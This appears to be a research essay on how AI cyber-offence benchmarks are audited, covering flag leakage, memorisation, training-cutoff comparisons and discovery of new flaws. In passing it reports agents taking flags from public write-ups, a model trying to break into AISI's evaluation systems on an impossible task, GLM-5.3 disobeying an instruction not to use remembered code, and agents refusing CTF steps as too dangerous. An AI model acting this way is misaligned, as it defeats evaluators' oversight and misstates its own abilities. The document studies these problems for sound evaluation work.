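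This rule is too strict about derived flags. People solve some cryptography puzzles by working out the answer on paper, and an agent that does the same has shown the skill being tested. If those flags count, the average drop is about 12 points.

Exposed flags account for 11 of the 12 points, but that probably overstates their effect on scores, because some agents that took an exposed flag could have solved the task properly. If half of those agents would have succeeded anyway, exposure inflated the average score by only 5 or 6 points. Rerunning the same tasks without the exposed flags would give the figure that Shao and colleagues call S_intended.

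The stricter scores also changed the models' order. The rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was 0.60 overall, ranging from −0.06 on the Hack The Box set to 0.88 on Cybench. With only six models, though, a few swaps between close scores can produce a low correlation. The model explained about 0.2% of the run-to-run variation in the corrections, less than random labels would be expected to explain. The benchmark explained 3.7% of that variation. The experiment gives no sign that one developer's models relied on shortcuts much more than another's.

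### Remembered methods

CTF-Abacus counts a solve as genuine if an agent remembers the bakery write-up, requests order number 1 and receives the flag, because the agent has still carried out an attack. The 1.6% figure is evidence of how often agents copied a flag from memory or the web, but they could have remembered the method more often than that.

It also includes only cases where an agent visibly relied on memory. A model may know a flag and still carry out the attack, in which case the flag first appears in the server's reply. Asking for the answer without tools, as Kassianik and colleagues did with their log-analysis questions, is a better way to detect such knowledge.

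Some of the 115 flags classified as derived may have been recalled, since a model could write a plausible derivation for an answer it already knew. If all 127 flags that first appeared in reasoning came from memory, recall would account for 12% of recoveries instead of 0.9%. This assumption is extreme, because human reviewers accepted most of the derivations.

Mohl and colleagues found one run that was hard to classify as either recall or skill. In a CVE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 stated that an application's secret key was "known" and used it to forge a login session without first looking for it. Neither the instructions nor any tool output had contained the key. The human grader and both AI reviewers rated this only a potential violation. The key was in the application's public source code, so a real attacker could have found it too, but the transcript can't show whether the model would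 have found it without remembering it.

Milner and colleagues' data contain some indirect evidence that agents were not recalling solution methods. Agents spent 52% of their steps gathering information, 19% analysing possible flaws and 15% exploiting them. An agent following a remembered solution should need to gather less information, though it might still run routine checks. The data lack a comparison with new tasks. If agents spent much longer gathering information before their first attack in a live competition than on equally hard old tasks, memory of the old solutions would be a likely explanation.

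Recall from training may be more common in other types of security test. Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning* reports that it was the dominant confirmed form of cheating in a benchmark that tests whether coding agents' fixes are secure. Endor Labs sells security products, so it has some interest in finding that coding agents are unreliable. The result is compatible with Milner and colleagues', because a model can memorise a public fix and submit it directly, without first attacking anything.

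### Unreachable targets and a low Cybench score

The 31.0% share of Cybench recoveries that were unsupported may reflect the setup as much as the benchmark. The models recovered flags in only 36% of their Cybench runs, although developers had reported scores above 80% for older models. The $3 limit probably explains part of this gap. It would hinder long attacks more than finding exposed flags, which takes only a few steps, so it would also raise the unsupported share.

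Some of the targets also weren't working. In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the website it was supposed to attack, so it found the write-up in the organisers' public code repository and took the flag from it. On InterCode-CTF, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it needed, said that the challenge was "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. Both agents had tried the intended route first. If the targets had worked, Claude might not have looked up the flag, and DeepSeek might not have recalled it, or might have recalled it without revealing that it had.

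AISI saw more extreme behaviour when it accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. Agents may be much more likely to look for shortcuts when a task is broken, so an auditor should check that every target works before treating the rate of shortcuts as typical.

Setup problems can also cause failures that don't reflect an agent's ability. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on CTF tasks and found that agents had refused key steps as "too dangerous". Mohl and colleagues cite an earlier AISI audit of 6,390 transcripts in which one model refused about 30% of its tasks. Milner and colleagues don't break down Cybench failures by cause, so refusals may have contributed there too.

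The overall rate of 1.6% for recall and lookup may not hold for Cybench, where the agents recovered only about 86 flags. At least one of the 17 recall and lookup cases came from InterCode-CTF. If the other 16 all came from Cybench, they would make up nearly a fifth of the flags recovered there.

A better setup could also change the share of recovered flags that are unsupported. With flags recovered in 36% of runs and 31% of those flags unsupported, about 11 in every 100 runs produce an unsupported flag. If larger budgets and working targets raised recovery to 80% and the number of unsupported flags stayed the same, their share would fall to about 14%.

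## Tests on real software

Readers of a transcript can't reliably tell whether an agent worked out an attack or remembered it. But when an agent finds a flaw in real software that nobody had reported, it can't have learned the attack from an advisory (the public notice describing a flaw), a patch or a working exploit, because none existed. Unreported flaws are therefore the hardest results to explain by memorisation, although the agent could still have recalled general techniques.

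Tests that use known flaws lack this protection. Suppose the online bakery ran on a real shop program and somebody reported the missing check in 2024. The advisory would name the faulty page, the patch would show the missing lines, and a researcher might have posted a script that downloads the owner's order. All three could be in the training data of a model trained in 2026. The agent would still have to get the program running, reach the faulty code and adapt the attack. But according to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, success on such a task can combine recall with reasoning and exploit development.

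Evaluators who use known flaws can limit the problem in several ways. They can compare results on flaws disclosed before and after a model's training cutoff, give every agent the public information at the start, or disguise the code. In one experiment, *AgentXploit* (2026) removed names, comments and file paths. Its main test required a working attack on the running program. According to the paper, remembered exploit strategies may still have helped.

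### Before and after the training cutoff

Some of the software flaws in CyberGym are too recent to have been in the tested models' training data. Wang and colleagues compared success on tasks from before and after each model's training cutoff, for the four models with more than 50 tasks after it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for two newer models on a harder version of the test. The last column is calculated from the published results.

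| Model | Benchmark | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CyberGym | 11.9% | 12.5% (11 of 88) | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | CyberGym | 9.7% | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | CyberGym | 7.7% | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.0 |
| o4-mini | CyberGym | 2.4% | 2.8% (4 of 142) | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 limit | CyberGym-E2E | 19.4% | 18.8% | 0.0 |
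| Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | CyberGym-E2E | 34.2% | 34.8% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2, $10 limit | CyberGym-E2E | 21.7% | 13.0% | 0.6 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the groups of recent tasks are small. Taken together, the four CyberGym models fell by about 0.1, with a margin of error of at least 0.4. A memory bonus as large as the 0.93 gap in CTFusion would probably have been detected, but a bonus of 0.3 could easily have been missed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 each fell by about 0.6, but two other OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o4-mini, showed no such fall.

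Models may also have little to remember about these flaws. CyberGym's main task describes the flaw, so the only thing left to remember is the crashing input, which is often an automatically generated binary file that no write-up explains. The absence of a large effect on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence about CTF tasks, whose write-ups explain each step.

Memory should matter more when the agent receives no description. In that setting, GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in 3.5% of all CyberGym tasks and in 5 of the 142 tasks (also 3.5%) from after its cutoff. This shows no sign of a drop, but with only five successes, the true rate on recent tasks could be between about 1% and 8%.

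In CyberGym-E2E's 920 tasks, agents get only a project's code and a way to build it, with no description of the flaw. They must find a flaw, write an input that triggers it, and patch it without breaking the program. The published results are consistent with 69 recent tasks for Opus 4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.2.

The cutoff comparison has another weakness here, because an agent succeeds if it finds and fixes any flaw. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.2% of the first 615 tasks, but its patch also stopped the recorded crash on only 7.6% of the 615, so most of its successes probably involved a different flaw. Shi and colleagues sort tasks by when the recorded flaw became public, which may be unrelated to when the other flaw became public. Counting only successes on the recorded flaw would be a cleaner test, but it would leave very few recent cases.

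Shi and colleagues also tested the 2026 models Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but didn't split the results by cutoff, so the comparison is missing for the models with the largest gains. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.9% of the 920 tasks, about three times the rate of GPT-5.2-Codex on the original 615.

Two other comparisons use flaws for which more help is available online. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested an agent on 100 Linux kernel flaws from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for working attacks. Many of these flaws have public write-ups and exploit code. The study found that success did not depend on whether a flaw came before or after the model's September 2024 cutoff. Flaws that depend on precise timing, which are hard to reproduce, made up 24% of both groups, so the groups seem reasonably well matched in that respect. But with 58 older flaws and 42 newer ones, the study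 could have missed a difference of up to about 20 percentage points.

Yan describes SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain) that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 207 of them, or 51%. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after its training cutoff, or 65%. The newer contracts may have been easier, but the model's success rate didn't collapse on attacks too recent for published accounts of them to be in its training data.

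### Giving every agent the patch

ExploitBench takes the second approach, using 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Every agent starts with the patch, so remembering where the flaw is gives no advantage. Lee and Brumley group the 16 graded steps into five tiers. For each tier, the table gives the number of flaws on which a model completed at least one step, using the best of three runs.

| Tier | What the agent must do | Mythos Preview | Best of eight public models |
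|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (2 steps) | run the patched code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggering (3 steps) | make the flawed version misbehave or crash where the patched one doesn't | 37 | 27 |
| Engine access (4 steps) | gain controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 16 |
| General access (5 steps) | read or write memory outside the sandbox, or learn where it is | 21 | 2 |
| Control (2 steps) | redirect the program or run the attacker's code | 18 | 1 |

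The sandbox is an isolated area of memory meant to contain the damage if an attacker gets into V8. ExploitBench leaves this protection on, as it is for Chrome users. In the spring 2026 tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview regularly escaped the sandbox, while the public models almost never did.

The patch provides much of the answer for the lower two tiers. It shows the agent which lines to reach, and many patches include a test that triggers the flaw. Success in the upper tiers is more informative, but remembering a published exploit for that flaw or standard methods for escaping the sandbox could still help a model.

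Lee and Brumley argue that their grader doesn't reward memorisation. Because it rearranges memory between rounds, it gave no credit to 429 submissions containing fixed memory addresses. I think this shows less than they claim. A remembered exploit could still pass if it works out the addresses as it runs. The 429 submissions also weren't necessarily copied from write-ups, since the example Lee and Brumley give is 0x12345678, an obvious placeholder.

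Lee and Brumley's observations of the runs are better evidence. Agents that made reliable progress read the patch, worked out which of V8's assumptions was wrong and used familiar techniques to build an attack on it. In one case, Mythos Preview used a route that Lee and the original exploit's author had privately discussed and rejected as too complex. A model replaying the published exploit would have taken a different route. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every run, and they don't split the results by training cutoff.

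In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) try to catch copied exploits after the agent has finished. Each task provides an input that triggers a known flaw, and the agent has to turn it into an attack that runs the agent's own code. AI judges then read the transcript and reject the run if the agent used a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit. In a comparison with human reviewers, one judge agreed on all 58 runs and the other on 56. However, the reviewers were checking whether the agent had used the intended flaw, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the judges recognise copying.

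According to Wang, Schiller and colleagues, complete solutions to most ExploitGym tasks aren't widely available, which reduces the risk that models are remembering them. They also describe GPT-5.4 attacking a flaw in V8 that had no published exploit and was reported in October 2025, after the model's cutoff. GPT-5.4 started with a five-line script that crashed only a debugging version of V8, and developed it into an attack that ran its own code on the normal version. The main defences were switched off for this test, and the model failed when the researchers switched them back on.

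### Planted flaws and remembered code

An evaluator can also plant a new flaw in existing software. The training data can't contain an advisory or exploit for that flaw, but it may contain the original code. A model that has memorized the original code may be able to find the flaw by comparing the two versions.

Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, on flaws planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. The remembered code provided an early clue in some runs but only supported a conclusion the model had already reached in others, so fewer than 80% of those successes depended on memory.

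In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly output remembered code anyway and used it to reach correct answers. This is another reason to distrust experiments, such as CTFusion's, that measure the effect of memory by telling a model to ignore it. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too.

The finding also makes the results of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge harder to interpret. The organisers planted flaws in open-source code, and the competing systems' language models may have memorised clean copies of that code. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helped.

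Remembering the code helps much less with a natural flaw that nobody has noticed, because the remembered copy usually contains the same flaw. Knowing a project well may still make it easier to search, as it would for a human.

### Attacking systems with no planted flaw

In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate areas for office work, management and research, all running standard security controls. AISI told the agents to recover the scrambled administrator password for the research area and gave them a starting machine but no hints.

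GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with about 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI says the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which agents had not done on its earlier ranges. The models could not have learned a route through the network in training, because AISI had just built it, though they might have learned about weaknesses in its Windows software.

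A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the agent reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also turned off one of Windows's main protections for passwords, and no human defenders were watching. These conditions make it hard to say how well the newer models would do against a real company, but they don't obviously explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and its successors succeeded.

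Irregular's FrontierCyber tests agents on real products, including phones, routers, databases and widely used programs for handling images and video. Irregular plants no flaws in them and doesn't tell the agent where to look. It published the first version of the design in late June 2026, after six months of work, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026).

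Each challenge specifies an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the product and its exact set-up. The objective might be to read the contacts on a phone or run code on a server. The configuration sets the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget. In one challenge, the agent controls an ordinary phone app with no special permissions and has to steal a file from the Downloads folder. Irregular lets the agent choose its method and checks the result with a hidden flag, much as in a CTF.

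Irregular also places markers in the system to detect partial progress. For example, a web browser shouldn't be able to find out which other apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the reasoning of an agent that has only browser access, the agent has probably got past one of the phone's protections.

Nobody knows in advance how hard an open challenge will be, or whether it has a solution. Irregular therefore predicts whether each challenge will be Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite, using factors such as how closely other researchers have examined the software, how often they have found flaws in it and how many steps an attack would probably need. After the runs, it compares these predictions with the models' results. This is sensible, but if evaluators lower a challenge's rating because a new model has solved it, they will hide some of the progress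 they want to measure. Keeping the original predictions alongside any revised ones would avoid that.

Challenges can also become easier over time, because once a vendor publishes a patch for a flaw found in one, information about the flaw may be available to the next model. To account for this, Irregular issues dated snapshots that record the challenges, software versions and scoring rules. Even on the same snapshot, it does not treat a June run and a September run as comparable, because information about the flaws may have come out in between. Comparing model generations fairly therefore requires running the old and new models at the same time. Some challenges deliberately use old software with known flaws, and Irregular labels these separately.

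### Early results from FrontierCyber

Irregular's announcement gives no success rates, but the company promises a fuller report. Irregular says that models solved some challenges and made partial progress on others, and that successive generations of models from several developers made measurable jumps. The models also found previously unknown flaws in several real systems, which Irregular was reporting to the vendors. In one phone challenge, a model combined several flaws in a new way to reach private information.

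Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports later FrontierCyber results by difficulty band. It says that success rates "remain low", although models had reached about 60% on the hard tier of Irregular's Atomic Tasks by late 2025. The gap doesn't show that the earlier gains came from memorization, since the Atomic Tasks are also private and a current phone is presumably a much harder target. The FrontierCyber rates also come from the scaffold that worked best with each model, so a typical scaffold would do worse.

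GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws that turned up in GPT-5.6 Sol's evaluation. Irregular concludes that the newer model had not crossed a new threshold, which seems fair if both models started with the same information. The conclusion would be less convincing if somebody had pointed GPT-5.5 to the faulty code, because an older or smaller model that recognises a flaw when shown the right function might never have found it in a large project. On CyberGym, a description of the flaw alone raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 3.5% to 9.4%, and crash reports and patches raised it further.

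### Counting new discoveries

CyberGym reports both how many projects agents searched and how many flaws they found, which is rare. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 look for flaws in the latest versions of 431 open-source projects. The agents received no descriptions of flaws, and people examined the resulting crashes.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 16 | 56 |
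| Confirmed new flaws | 7 | 22 |
| Flaws confirmed per 100 crashes | 44 | 39 |
| Success on known CyberGym flaws | 9.4% | 22.0% |

The two models found 25 different flaws in total, including four that both found. Several crashes can have the same cause, so the remaining crashes weren't necessarily false alarms. The projects already used OSS-Fuzz, so automated testing had probably removed many of the easiest flaws.

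These figures also allow a small test of whether benchmark gains carry over. GPT-5 led GPT-4.1 by 1.0 in log-odds on known flaws and by roughly 1.1 on unknown flaws, where it found about three times as many. If its benchmark lead had come mainly from memory, the lead should have shrunk on the unknown flaws. The margin of error is about 0.9, so a moderate contribution from memory can't be ruled out, and both models date from 2025. Still, few comparisons use the same two models on both public tasks and problems with no known solution.

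Agents exposed another nine unreported flaws by accident while trying to reproduce old ones. They produced 759 inputs that crashed the patched program as well. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest version, and Wang and colleagues traced them to the nine flaws, which had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. When the paper came out, project maintainers had patched 10 of the 34 flaws from both exercises. For the other 24, readers mostly had to rely on the researchers' own checks.

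Agents often exploit a different flaw from the one they were given. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them, and Mythos Preview captured 226 but used it for only 157. In some of the other attacks, the agent audited the code for other weaknesses. These attacks are evidence of flexible skill, but not necessarily of new discoveries, because the software is old and the agent may have already known about its other flaws.

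### Missing denominators and unreported failures

GPT-5 found 22 flaws in 431 projects. Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so these could be most of the flaws in those projects or very few. The number of projects searched can partly stand in for the unknown total, which gives a rate of about one flaw for every 20 projects. But this rate depends on which projects the researchers chose and how much they spent on each.

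Evaluators can measure what share of flaws a model finds by using flaws they already know about but that are too recent to be in its training data. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested eight models on 15 flaws in Fider, a program for collecting user feedback. The patches for these flaws came out after all eight models' training cutoffs. The agents had no internet access and used the same scaffold. Pedhapati and colleagues conclude that open-weight models trail the best closed models by a narrow and shrinking margin. They work for Hacktron, which sells security testing. Two other companies that build AI security tools first found the flaws, so the test leaves out any that such tools tend to miss.

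Comparisons across model generations are also scarce. Zero Energy has one, but it measures only one objective on one network. CyberGym's search for new flaws covers only two models, released a few months apart. FrontierCyber could eventually provide a longer series if Irregular keeps rerunning older models and publishes the results.

Selective reporting is harder to fix. A company that announces a flaw in a famous program rarely says how many other programs its agents searched without success, how many false reports people had to discard or how much an expert steered the search. Irregular points out that the results of searching live software for flaws depend on the choice of system, timing, tools, the operator and luck. A find proves that a model can sometimes discover new flaws with the help it had, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

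Outsiders also have to wait to check a discovery. Publishing the details immediately would help attackers, so Wang and colleagues withheld theirs until the maintainers had released a patch or 90 days had passed. Once the flaw is public, other researchers can examine it, but they can no longer use it to test whether a newer model would have found it unaided.
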